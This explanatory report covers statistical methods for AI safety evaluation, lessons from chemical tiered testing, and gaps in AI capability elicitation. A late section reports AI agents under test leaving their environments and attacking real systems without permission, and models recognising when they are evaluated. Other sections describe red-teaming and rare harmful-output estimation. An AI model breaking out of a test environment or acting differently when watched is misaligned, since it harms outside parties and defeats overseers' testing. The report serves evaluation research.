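A fixed-length test would need 181 trials to keep both error rates within 5%, and would flag a model with five or more failures. Wald's test needs about 110 trials on average for a model that fails 1% of the time and about 80 for one that fails 5% of the time. Models in between take longer, and at a failure rate of about 2.5% a run can easily go past 181 trials because the running total has no tendency to move either way.

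Clearing a model shows that the results fit a failure rate of 1% much better than one of 5%, but the true rate could still be above 1%. After 72 straight passes, a rate of 4% is still plausible.

### Why early looks need a correction

Wald designed his boundaries for a tester who checks after every trial, whereas an ordinary significance test assumes a single check at the end. If the tester checks along the way and stops at the first significant result, each check adds another chance of a false alarm. With five evenly spaced checks at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a tester who keeps checking forever is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

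The error can also favour the developer. A team that wants to release a model could check the results after each batch of prompts and stop the first time they look safe enough. This makes the team more likely to clear a dangerous model.

Group-sequential designs, common in clinical trials, fix the number of checks in advance and require stronger evidence at each check than a single test would. The statistician Stuart Pocock's version uses the same standard at every check. With five checks, a significance level of about 1.6% at each one keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%.

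Anytime-valid methods let the tester check the results as often as they like and stop for any reason. They work like a betting game. Suppose a tester starts with $1 and bets against the claim that a model fails 1% of the time. Each failure multiplies the money by 5 and each pass multiplies it by 0.96, the same ratios as in Wald's test. If the claim is true, the bets are fair, and the chance of the money ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. So a tester who rejects the claim at $20 has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, however often they check.

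The same idea gives confidence sequences, which are ranges for a model's true score that the tester can update after every question. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, explain that an ordinary 95% confidence interval is 95% reliable only if the sample size is chosen beforehand. A 95% confidence sequence has a 95% chance of containing the true score throughout the test, so the tester can stop as soon as the range is narrow enough. At any given sample size, however, the range is wider than an ordinary confidence interval.

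Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, try to reduce this disadvantage. At each step, their procedure estimates the probability that the full-length test would reject the claim, and stops if that probability is high enough.

### What early stopping has saved

In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) applied Pocock's method to stored results from 206 models that answer questions about images. The full test had about 14,400 questions. Testers who accepted a margin of ±2.5 points on a model's score could have stopped after about a fifth of the questions, or after about half for a margin of ±1.5 points.

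Arviv and colleagues also compared 1,000 pairs of models from the top 50. When two models were more than 2 points apart, stopping early usually saved at least 60% of the work. About a quarter of the pairs were too close to separate even with the full test. A fixed sample of 1,200 questions separated only 55% of the pairs, while the sequential method, which could continue testing when the result was close, separated 76%.

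The trial most like a safety screen dropped any model that was clearly scoring below 60 points and tested the rest until the margin of error was ±2 points. This took 30% of the full number of questions, compared with 50% without the cut-off. A developer could treat an indicative threshold in the same way, because extra questions add little once a model is clearly above or below it. But these were general tests of ability, and the method assumes that the results are independent.

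*CELEUS* (2026) reports that an anytime-valid method reached its target precision with 54% to 62% fewer graded answers than earlier methods. The method runs the model on every question before choosing which answers to grade, so it saves expert time but not computing. That would help most when specialists must judge whether an answer is dangerous.

Hsu and Shekhar used older models' results to pick the questions likely to reveal most about a new one, but picking at random sometimes worked better. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten model evaluations, notes that how much testing sequential methods save depends on how difficult the decision is. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) used Wald's test to decide when a model had generated enough candidate answers, and found that it worked well in practice, but Wald's error guarantee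 did not apply.

Sequential methods can also make red-teaming more rigorous. Testers often use only 10 to 50 cases and choose each one based on the last result. Zhou and colleagues developed a betting method for this kind of search, and it sometimes reached a conclusion after 20 cases. A pass is weaker evidence than a confirmed weakness. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass can certify the whole system only if the tester's strategy would eventually find any weakness that exists.

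### The rule of three

Even a test with no failures leaves room for a low failure rate. If a model fails with probability p in each trial, the chance that it passes n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at the 95% level:

upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 1% after 300 clean trials, or 0.1% after 3,000. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 clean trials. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the exact figure as 299,572. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 474,000 trials in total.

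Such low rates matter because AI models receive so many requests. If a model received a million dangerous requests a day and gave a harmful answer to 1 in 100,000 of them, it would give ten harmful answers a day.

A developer may be able to afford 300,000 short prompts with automated grading, but 300,000 longer tasks would cost almost $1 million at the median of $163 that Ndzomga found for a 50-task run. Nobody has that many distinct tasks, either. Expert grading, at five minutes per answer, would take 25,000 hours.

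The rule applies only to how often a model does something. If a tester gets a model to write a working attack and can repeat the result, the model has that ability, however many earlier attempts failed.

### When prompts resemble one another

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but test designers often write a few hundred templates and vary the wording of each. A model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the others, so each extra version adds less information than a new request would.

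Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the average number of prompts in a group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. Suppose a developer runs 300,000 prompts made from 12,000 templates with 25 versions each, and the correlation is only 0.1. The design effect is 3.4, so the 300,000 prompts give about as much information as 88,000 independent ones. The upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 3.4 in 100,000. The developer would need more than a million prompts in groups of this size to get back to the original bound. Kaur warns that the correction is approximate and recommends a statistical model that represents the correlation directly.

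Repeated answers to the same prompt cause a similar problem. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, for which Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and found harmful behaviour on four prompts. Treating each prompt as one trial gives a 95% range of about 0.3% to 3.1% for the share of prompts that can produce a harmful answer. But the failure rate per answer is more relevant to users, and readers cannot calculate it because the report omits how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful.

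### Kaur's evidential ceiling

In a preprint, Kaur, who is affiliated with the company APIsec Research Labs, asks how much a clean result should change anyone's mind. Kaur defines a test's "evidential ceiling" as the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds that a model is dangerous when the number of trials is limited.

The derivation compares two possibilities. Either the model produces harmful answers at an elevated rate p, or it does so at a lower, acceptable rate rp, where r is usually one half. A run of n clean trials multiplies the odds of the elevated rate by

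[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^n ≈ e^(−np(1 − r))

This is the same calculation as in Wald's test, without the logarithm. When p is tiny, a pass is almost equally likely under both possibilities and hardly changes the odds. If N is the largest number of trials that the tester can afford, and the tester wants a clean result to multiply the odds by τ or less, this works only when the elevated rate is above

−ln(τ) / [N(1 − r)]

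With a limit of 100,000 trials, a clean result can halve the odds only if the elevated rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur argues that for rarer harms, developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

The choice of τ depends on how bad each mistake would be. If a model is as likely to be dangerous as safe before testing, and releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, a clean result must cut the odds of danger a hundredfold to justify release. The table shows how many clean trials Kaur's formulas require. The last column shows how often a model with the stated failure rate would pass all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set.

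| Failure rate | Clean trials to rule it out (95%) | To halve the odds | To cut the odds 100-fold | Chance of a clean AdvBench result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 138 | 915 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,386 | 9,204 | 59% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 13,862 | 92,097 | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 138,629 | 921,028 | 99.5% |

Kaur then checked eight test suites, with 250 to 2,100 prompts each, against these requirements. Seven are large enough to rule out a failure rate of 1%, but none can rule out 1 in 1,000. Comparing two models takes even more prompts. An 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,700 prompts for each model, more than any of the eight suites has.

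Kaur's audit used the size of each suite and assumed failure rates, so the results do not show how dangerous any model is or how good the questions are. The suites also measure different things. XSTest, the only one too small to rule out a 1% failure rate, consists of safe prompts that test whether a model refuses too much. SafetyBench, the largest, is a multiple-choice test.

Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a failure. At a failure rate of 1%, a clean run of 520 prompts provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one failure. A tester would expect about five failures at that rate, so both results suggest that the true rate is lower, and the clean run suggests it more strongly. The comparison is more useful for rarer harms. If the two possible rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, a clean run cuts the odds of the higher rate by 23%, while a run with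 one failure raises them by 54%.

The mathematics dates from 1983, as Kaur acknowledges, and anyone can check it, but the assumptions need more care. The trials must be roughly independent, and the rule for deciding what counts as harmful must stay fixed. Counting borderline answers as harmful would raise the failure rate and make it easier to measure.

The test prompts must also resemble the ones the model will meet in use. Kaur compared AdvBench and another suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user messages and found that the test prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the messages. The suites therefore do not represent ordinary use, though they may still resemble real attacks. A clean result is also weaker evidence if poor elicitation failed to bring out the model's full capabilities.

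Kaur's formula also shows why a few skilled red-teaming campaigns can provide more evidence than thousands of fixed prompts. Suppose a campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign then cuts the odds of danger by a factor of nine, as much as about 4,400 clean prompts for a harm with a 1 in 1,000 failure rate. If the campaign would instead succeed against 85% of safe models, five failures in a row would cut the odds by less than a factor of eight. These success rates are invented, and a developer would have to measure the real ones, partly by running the campaign against a model already known to be dangerous. Kaur says developers routinely build such models but rarely report how often their red teams succeed against them.

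Each campaign counts as only one trial, even if an expert sends 100 prompts, because each prompt is based on the last answer and so is not independent. To repeat the trial, a different expert would have to start again without knowing what the first one tried.

### Estimating rare behaviour from smaller samples

Recording only whether each answer was harmful discards information about how close the model came to failing. Several research groups have used that information to estimate failure rates with far fewer trials.

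In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed that sampling one answer per request can miss most of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. They gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. The model answered harmfully 1.6% of the time when they sampled one answer to each request, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer when they sampled 10,000 answers to each.

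To avoid collecting so many samples, they used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered version and then corrected for the change. Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the altered version are harmful, and each was 1,000 times as likely to come from that version as from the original. Each counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer, so the estimated rate for the original is 50 / (500 × 1,000), or 1 in 10,000. In their experiments, 500 samples were enough to estimate rates near that size, and the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing.

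The method needs access to the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single exchanges with small models that do not reason step by step before answering. An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and such judges make mistakes. According to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), the estimate also becomes unreliable if the altered version seldom produces a kind of failure that the original does produce, because the few examples that turn up receive very large weights. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) instead sample only from the original model and spend more of the budget on unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards a failure.

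For models whose weights are not available, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) breaks a rare event into more common steps. The method starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the most extreme answers and generates similar prompts from them, repeating until the answers are extreme enough. If each round keeps the top tenth, five rounds reach behaviour with a probability of 1 in 100,000. The method can work with as few as 200 answers. The researchers used it on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but they measured excessively long and repetitive answers, which are easy to score by degree, rather than harmful ones. The random prompts were also artificial, so the estimates do not show how often the behaviour would occur in real use.

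In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, used a small set of queries to forecast the worst case in a much larger set. They measured the probability that each query would produce a particular harmful response, then fitted a line to the ten highest probabilities, showing how the maximum rises with the number of queries. Extending the line gives a forecast of the highest probability among, say, 90,000 queries.

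They tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000 queries, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact piece of text, which takes little computation but misses answers that give the same information in different words. A smaller experiment that sampled whole answers also gave fairly accurate forecasts.

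A tenfold margin is wide for a release decision, but a rough forecast may be enough to show that a model needs more study. The method also assumes that the highest probabilities follow a statistical pattern called a Gumbel tail, and that this pattern continues beyond the data. Jones and colleagues tested the method on query sets up to 1,000 times as large as the original, but popular models receive billions of queries a day.

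They also assume that future queries will be like the test queries and that users will not adapt when the model refuses. Real attackers do adapt, and a small change can matter a lot. Angell and colleagues found that a simple rewording of one question about spreading xenophobia raised the Phi-4 model's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer from about 1 in a million to 19%. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecasts with real queries after release, which would make them less dependent on guesses about how people will use the model.

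## Hazards that tiered chemical testing failed to detect

Statistical methods can show how often a known kind of failure occurs, but they don't help with a hazard that the test does not measure. Chemical regulators have dealt with such hazards for decades. Several chemicals were in wide use before anyone learned that they killed wildlife, caused tumours in animals or affected the developing brain. Some had passed the usual tests, and others had never undergone a test that could have detected the problem.

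Testing can fail in three ways. A screen may measure the wrong thing, such as the effect on a resistant species. It may measure the right thing but not thoroughly enough, for example by watching animals for two days when the harm takes weeks. Or the tests may produce a warning that nobody follows up. A longer or more careful test can fix the second problem, but a test on a resistant species will clear the chemical every time, and a better screen won't help if nobody acts on the result.

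Thalidomide is the best-known failure of safety testing. The sedative caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around 1960, before regulators had modern tiered schemes, so it does not belong on this list.

### Diclofenac: a species nobody tested

In the 1990s, people in South Asia began treating cattle with diclofenac, a common anti-inflammatory painkiller. When treated animals died, their owners left the carcasses in the open, where vultures ate them. The drug destroys the kidneys of vultures in the genus *Gyps*, which die within days. By early 2002, the number of these vultures had fallen by more than 95%. *Ecotoxicology in the Context of Biodiversity Loss* (Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci, 2026) calls this probably the fastest population crash of any bird.

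Probably no tiered scheme considered this danger. Regulators' standard toxicity tests do not include vultures, and nobody had recognised the carcasses of treated animals as a route of exposure. Regulators often treat slow breakdown in the environment as a warning sign, but diclofenac breaks down fairly quickly, so a screen for persistence would not have flagged it. Even a test on vultures could have missed the danger if it had used the North American turkey vulture, which tolerates the drug fairly well.

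Researchers discovered the harm because vultures were disappearing across a subcontinent. They found traces of diclofenac and signs of kidney failure in dead wild vultures from India, Pakistan and Nepal, according to *Removing the Threat of Diclofenac to Critically Endangered Asian Vultures*. India banned veterinary diclofenac in 2006, more than ten years after the decline began, and Nepal and Pakistan followed later that year. By 2007 India had about one oriental white-backed vulture for every thousand it had in the early 1990s. *The Population Decline of Gyps Vultures in India and Nepal Has Slowed* reports that the decline in those two countries has since slowed.

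The bans removed one drug but did not close the gap in testing. Two similar drugs, ketoprofen and nimesulide, also proved highly toxic to *Gyps* vultures, while a third, meloxicam, did not.

### 6PPD: a harmful breakdown product

Tyre makers have used a chemical called 6PPD since the 1960s to stop ozone from cracking rubber. The 6PPD reacts with the ozone before the rubber can, which forms 6PPD-quinone. Rain washes the quinone off roads and into streams.

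In the US Pacific Northwest, coho salmon were dying after storms, before they could spawn. Biologists began documenting the deaths systematically in the 1990s, in city streams where habitat had been restored for the fish. In the worst streams, more than 90% of returning adults could die in a year, according to *Roadway Runoff Induced Acute Mortality in Juvenile Coho Salmon*. Researchers linked the deaths first to traffic and then to tyre rubber. *6PPD and 6PPD-Q Induce Mitochondrial Dysfunction in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* recounts that they identified the cause, 6PPD-quinone, in 2021. By then 6PPD, the tyre additive it forms from, had been in use for more than 50 years.

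6PPD is older than modern tiered schemes, so none of them screened it before it went on sale. But testing 6PPD alone would not have been enough, since a chemical can become more harmful after it enters the environment. Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci give the example of a group of detergents that do not act like oestrogen, the female sex hormone, but break down into a chemical that does.

A standard test of the quinone itself could also have failed to detect the hazard. Zebrafish and fathead minnows, two small fish that regulators commonly use, are at least 100 times less sensitive to it than coho. Chum salmon, a close relative of coho, showed no symptoms when exposed to tyre particles that killed coho. *Acute Toxicity Testing of the Tire Rubber–Derived Chemical 6PPD‐quinone* reports that better measurements lowered the concentration estimated to kill half of a group of coho from a first estimate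 of 0.79 micrograms per litre to 0.095.

Regulators try to allow for untested species by dividing a test result by a safety margin called an assessment factor. Suppose a standard test fish is 100 times less sensitive than coho, so that half die at 9.5 micrograms per litre. Dividing by 100 gives 0.095 micrograms per litre, which would still kill half of the coho. A regulator would have needed a much larger margin to protect coho, without knowing that such a sensitive species existed.

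By May 2026 neither the United States nor the European Union had banned 6PPD, but the discovery had led to lawsuits, closer scrutiny by regulators and efforts to keep the quinone out of stormwater.

### TBBPA: cancer without DNA damage

Some chemicals cause cancer without damaging DNA, for instance by disturbing hormones or making cells divide more often. A mutation test cannot detect these chemicals, which is one reason the Ames test misses so many carcinogens. Tetrabromobisphenol A (TBBPA), a flame retardant in circuit boards and plastics, passed the mutation tests and later caused tumours in animals.

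The UK assessed TBBPA for the EU in 2006, when world production was about 150,000 tonnes a year. Ames tests and tests on yeast and human blood cells were negative. Nobody had done a cancer study in animals or people. According to the European Chemicals Bureau's *2,2’,6,6’-Tetrabromo-4,4’-isopropylidenediphenol (Tetrabromobisphenol-A or TBBP-A)* (2006), the assessors saw nothing in the mutation tests or repeated-exposure studies to raise concern about cancer. They did not ask for a cancer study. This was in effect tiered testing, because reassuring results from the cheaper tests removed the reason to run the expensive one.

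The US National Toxicology Program ran the expensive two-year test anyway, and reported in 2014 that TBBPA had caused tumours in the uterus in rats, and in the liver and blood vessels in male mice. The EPA (2015) classed TBBPA as likely to cause cancer in people. In September 2021, 15 years after the UK's assessment, a committee of the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) proposed labelling it as a presumed human carcinogen, while accepting that it does not damage DNA (*Opinion proposing harmonised classification and labelling*, 2021). One theory is that it causes tumours by blocking enzymes that help the body get rid of oestrogen.

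These results come from animals given high doses. The lowest dose in the two-year studies averaged 179 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, more than 900 times the 2006 assessment's highest estimate of human intake from the environment, so the risk to the public may be small. But regulators run mutation tests to find hazards, and these tests did not detect this one.

The EU's later rules for industrial chemicals, known as REACH, might not have led to a cancer study of TBBPA either. A company may have to do one only if it makes or imports more than 1,000 tonnes of a chemical a year and many people are likely to come into contact with it. The chemical must also be a suspected mutagen or have caused abnormal cell growth in earlier animal studies. TBBPA is not a mutagen, and it caused no lesions in the uterus when the National Toxicology Program dosed rats and mice for about three months.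 Abnormal growth there appeared only in the two-year cancer study, so it could not have been the earlier evidence needed to require that study.

*A modular strategy for the testing and assessment of non-genotoxic carcinogens* (Louekari and Jacobs, 2024) found that EU authorities had never used the abnormal-growth condition in a legal decision to require a cancer study. No country requires companies to screen for carcinogens that don't damage DNA, and most of the available tests still need validation. Since 2016, an expert group at the OECD, which sets international standards for chemical tests, has been working out how to combine these tests.

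Louekari and Jacobs propose a sequence for regulators to follow. Assessors would start with existing data and computer predictions. They would then look in cells for early changes, such as activated hormone receptors, and for later ones, such as sustained growth. A positive result on an early test would help them choose the next test but would not be enough to label the chemical a carcinogen.

### Neonicotinoids: tests that were too short

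Regulators test pesticides on bees in tiers. They estimate a bee's worst-case exposure and compare it with the dose that kills half of a group of honey bees in the laboratory. Many pesticides get no further than this first tier, according to *Breaking the cycle*. More realistic studies, such as measurements of residues in pollen and nectar, follow only if the estimated exposure is too close to the lethal dose or other data raise concerns.

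Neonicotinoids are insecticides that spread through a plant's tissues, so farmers can apply them as a coating on seeds. *Effects of Insecticides and Microbiological Contaminants on Apis mellifera Health* explains that when regulators first authorised them, the tests were based on the assumption that farmers would spray pesticides. Regulators expected bees to encounter the chemical only on the treated crop, around the time of spraying. With coated seeds, bees can take in small amounts from pollen and nectar long after planting. A test that counts deaths after 48 hours may not detect the effects of these small amounts.

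*Chronic oral exposure to field-realistic pesticide combinations via pollen and nectar* describes an experiment in which researchers fed solitary bees realistic amounts of two neonicotinoids, acetamiprid and imidacloprid. None of the treatments increased deaths, but some left the bees much less active and less able to control their body temperature. Acetamiprid did no harm, even though the bees ate twice as much of it as of imidacloprid. A test that counted only deaths would have rated both chemicals as safe. The usual screen covered the right chemicals and the right kind of animal, but it was too short and its measure was too crude.

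Farmers began using neonicotinoids in 1991, and researchers discovered many of the non-lethal effects only afterwards. *Neonicotinoids in bees* (Blacquière, Smagghe and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 15 years of research on the dangers to bees. From December 2013, 22 years after the first use, the EU restricted three neonicotinoids on crops where bees might be exposed.

Scientists still disagreed about how much these chemicals harmed colonies in the field. In 2014, *Risks of neonicotinoid insecticides to honeybees* described a growing consensus that beekeepers' main problems were mites, poor nutrition and disease. *Comparative chronic toxicity of three neonicotinoids on New Zealand packaged honey bees* cites an estimate that the restrictions cost Europe's oilseed rape industry €880 million a year in income.

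By 2021 the EU's screening covered more than short-term deaths, according to *The Power of Drosophila melanogaster for Modeling Neonicotinoid Effects on Pollinators*. It included a ten-day exposure and treated a pesticide as unsafe if it shrank a colony by more than 7%. Ten days is still short compared with the life of a colony. According to the EU guidance itself, nobody could yet calculate how non-lethal effects in first-tier tests would affect colonies, so it might underestimate the risk.

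### Chlorpyrifos: a warning that nobody followed up

A developmental neurotoxicity study tests whether a chemical harms the growing brain. Under a 2013 EU regulation quoted in *Investigation into experimental toxicological properties of plant protection products*, a pesticide may undergo this study when earlier toxicity studies suggest such harm. But according to *Potential developmental neurotoxicity of pesticides used in Europe*, a developing brain can be damaged by exposures far below those that harm an adult brain. If the earlier studies look only at adult animals, they may find no harm at a dose that would harm a fetus, and the developmental study may never be done.

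In 1998, the manufacturer of chlorpyrifos, a widely used insecticide, paid for an in-depth study of it. A contract laboratory gave pregnant rats one of three doses, kept dosing them after they gave birth, and then measured the pups' brains. It reported effects only at the highest dose. The mothers in that group were ill, and the laboratory blamed the pups' smaller brains on poor nutrition.

Mie, Rudén and Grandjean (2018), in *Safety of Safety Evaluation of Pesticides*, obtained the full study under freedom of information law and reanalysed its raw data. In pups on the two lower doses, the height of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement, was 8% to 11% lower relative to brain weight than in untreated pups. The mothers on these doses showed no general signs of illness, so poor nutrition was an unlikely explanation. The difference was statistically significant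 in both sexes, even with only six pups of each sex per dose.

The EPA had noticed some of the problems. The laboratory had averaged its results across brain regions, which can hide damage to a single region, and the EPA called this an "inappropriate and inconclusive manipulation of the data". But the EPA apparently did not ask the manufacturer for a correction. The laboratory had also failed to detect behavioural changes in animals exposed to lead, which is known to harm the developing brain. This made the study weak as well as misreported, because a laboratory that cannot detect the effects of lead may also miss those of a pesticide.

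The new analysis came twenty years after the study. Experts advising the EU discussed the 1998 study in April 2019, and most agreed that the effects on the brain were relevant despite the study's limitations, according to *Statement on the available outcomes of the human health assessment*. By then, an EPA assessment had recommended a daily limit 500 to 800 times lower than the EU's, based on studies of harm to children's development.

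Mie and colleagues suggest that regulators should commission such studies themselves, so that the laboratory does not work for the company whose product it tests. They accept that their findings on chlorpyrifos and a related pesticide cannot show how common biased reporting is.

Regulators can also disregard a warning from another country. Spain authorised diclofenac for veterinary use in 2013, seven years after India banned it. In 2020 the drug killed a cinereous vulture, the first such death documented there, according to *Tracing Veterinary Pharmaceuticals through Regurgitated Pellets*. Spain has not had a collapse like the one in South Asia.

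### Why the known failures are a biased sample

Defenders of tiered testing can object that a list of failures leaves out the successes. If a screen flags a dangerous chemical and the company abandons it, no animals die and the case attracts little attention. In the invented example of 1,000 chemicals, the screen catches 40 hazards and misses 10. Someone who heard only about the 10 misses might think the screen was useless, but the list of misses would be just as long if the screen had caught 400 hazards.

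These cases therefore cannot show how often screening fails, but they are better evidence of the kinds of hazard a particular screen will miss, because the reasons for the failures are fairly clear. For example, a mutation test will miss carcinogens that do not cause mutations, however many other carcinogens it detects.

The sample may also leave out many failures. Researchers have conclusively linked only a few of the roughly 350,000 chemicals registered worldwide to harm in wildlife. Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci argue that this doesn't show the rest are mostly harmless, because people notice dead vultures and salmon, but a less visible species could disappear without anyone knowing. If only two of every ten hazards that a screen misses are ever discovered, the true number of misses is five times the known number.

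Many chemicals never get even a cheap test. Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci cite an estimate that data on toxicity to aquatic life exist for only 11% of the chemicals registered in the EU. More than 2,000 new chemicals come into use each year. They criticise current testing but would keep tiers, using computer models and cell tests to choose which chemicals to study further. They would also develop models that predict which untested species are likely to be sensitive.

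Ecologists discovered the hazards of diclofenac and 6PPD-quinone by watching what happened outside the laboratory. The National Toxicology Program found the tumours from TBBPA by studying the chemical in depth after it had passed the cheaper tests. Both field observation and in-depth study can find a hazard that nobody designed a screen to detect.

### AI behaviour that ability tests do not measure

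In 2026, more than one AI developer disclosed that models under test had reached real computer systems outside the test. The main tests for dangerous abilities could not have predicted this. OpenAI's Scalable Evaluations measured ability, and so did the cybersecurity benchmark that OpenAI's agents were taking when they broke into Hugging Face. Neither measured whether an agent would attack a real company without permission.

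Some tests of behaviour existed, including OpenAI's alignment tests and METR's assessments of the risk that AI systems would escape human control. It is unclear whether any routine set of tests had measured how often an agent would leave its test environment to complete a task. To measure this, a test would have to give the agent a realistic opportunity to leave and a reason to do so.

The ability tests did not measure what the agents would choose to do, which is what mattered for this hazard. Harder cybersecurity tasks would have given a better estimate of what the agents could do, but would still not have measured their choices. Developers therefore need separate tests for what agents can do and what they choose to do. They also need to monitor agents during every test, because this can reveal behaviour that the test was not designed to measure.

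An AI agent can cause real harm while evaluators are testing it, whereas a chemical in a rat study normally stays in the laboratory. Axios reported that some evaluators therefore want outside testing during training instead of just before release. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argued that a capable model with harmful aims would already cause damage during training or internal tests.

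Another difficulty, which earlier testing would not remove, is that models increasingly recognise when someone is evaluating them. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators then have to work out how such a model would behave outside the test. He thought earlier tests, closer monitoring and more secure test environments would all help, but none would solve the problem of containing a system much smarter than its testers.

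## Weak elicitation and missed capabilities in AI screening

AI tests can miss an ability even when designed to measure it. A model may need clear instructions, suitable tools, several attempts and a lot of computing power to succeed, and a cheap screening test provides little of this. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score on such a test and its score after a fuller effort to draw out the ability.

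Quick screening tests tend to produce false negatives, because a model seldom solves a hard problem by luck but can fail for many reasons other than lack of ability. Running more trials with the same prompts and tools does not correct this error. If a model fails 3,000 times in a row, the tester learns that it almost never succeeds under those conditions, but not how it would do with better prompts or tools.

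Tiered testing can make this worse. AISI said it had low confidence that its automated first-tier tests bring out a model's most advanced abilities. Its staff tailor the elicitation to the particular model in the second tier, which they start when first-tier results suggest that an ability has increased. A model with a misleadingly low first-tier score therefore tends not to get the tailored elicitation that could correct it.

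### Refusals, prompts and repeated attempts

Software that grades answers usually marks a refusal as wrong. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 questions and answers 50 of the other 70 correctly. It scores 50%, although it was right on 71% of the questions it attempted. With an indicative threshold of 60%, the developer would clear the model.

Developers avoid this by testing a version of the model that seldom refuses, but making one can damage the model. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a 2024 forum post about the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, quotes Anthropic's report on its Claude 3 model. Anthropic had removed refusals from a finished model, which it considered worse than training a version without them from the start. This method might have weakened the model's abilities or made them harder to bring out. Anthropic also warned that further fine-tuning could produce a "quite substantial"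 jump.

Testers can also raise scores by asking the model to reason step by step before it answers (chain-of-thought prompting) or by collecting several answers and keeping the best (best-of-N sampling). Anthropic acknowledged in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) that it had left these techniques out of some of its early tests, and thought they might have improved the results slightly.

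Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed published results on improvements such as better prompts, tools and ways of choosing between answers in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*. They estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same gain in score. Most of the improvements were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase, though each helped only with certain tasks. Leading models now reason step by step without being asked, so a missing chain-of-thought prompt matters less than it did. Computing budgets and harnesses have become more important.

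The number of attempts matters most for tasks that a model can do only occasionally. If a model succeeds in 5% of independent attempts, a tester who tries once has a 5% chance of seeing a success. With ten attempts the chance is 40%, and with 50 it is 92%. An attacker who can tell whether an attempt has worked, as when breaking into a computer, can keep trying until one does.

Anthropic allowed for this when it tested how well Claude 3 could work on its own, counting a task as passed if the model succeeded in at least one of ten attempts. But there were only five tasks, and the warning level was a pass rate of 50%. A commenter on the forum post pointed out that a model above that level could easily pass only two of the five. A model that can do 60% of such tasks has about a 32% chance of passing two or fewer.

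### Computing budgets

Evaluators usually stop an agent after it has used a set number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Until late 2025 this limit rarely changed the result, because models soon got stuck and a larger budget mostly led to more failed attempts. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, found that newer models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual.

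AISI let models use up to 50 million tokens per attempt on a set of private cybersecurity tasks. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That would be about 5.4 points per doubling, so if the pattern continued, an attacker who used eight times as many tokens (400 million) could expect another 16 points.

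AISI's samples showed that success rises with the budget, but they were too small to measure the success rates precisely. AISI also could not determine how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the harness, which summarised earlier work so that agents could keep going.

Later in 2026, AISI tested other subjects in *More compute, more capability*. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. On maths and academic questions, the gain was about 22% with up to 5 million tokens. But on HealthBench, a healthcare test, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an attack. A small budget may therefore distort a hacking test more than a set of biology questions.

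A score that has levelled off can still underestimate what a model can do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that when more compute doesn't help, the model may have reached its limit, or the test may not let it use the extra compute well.

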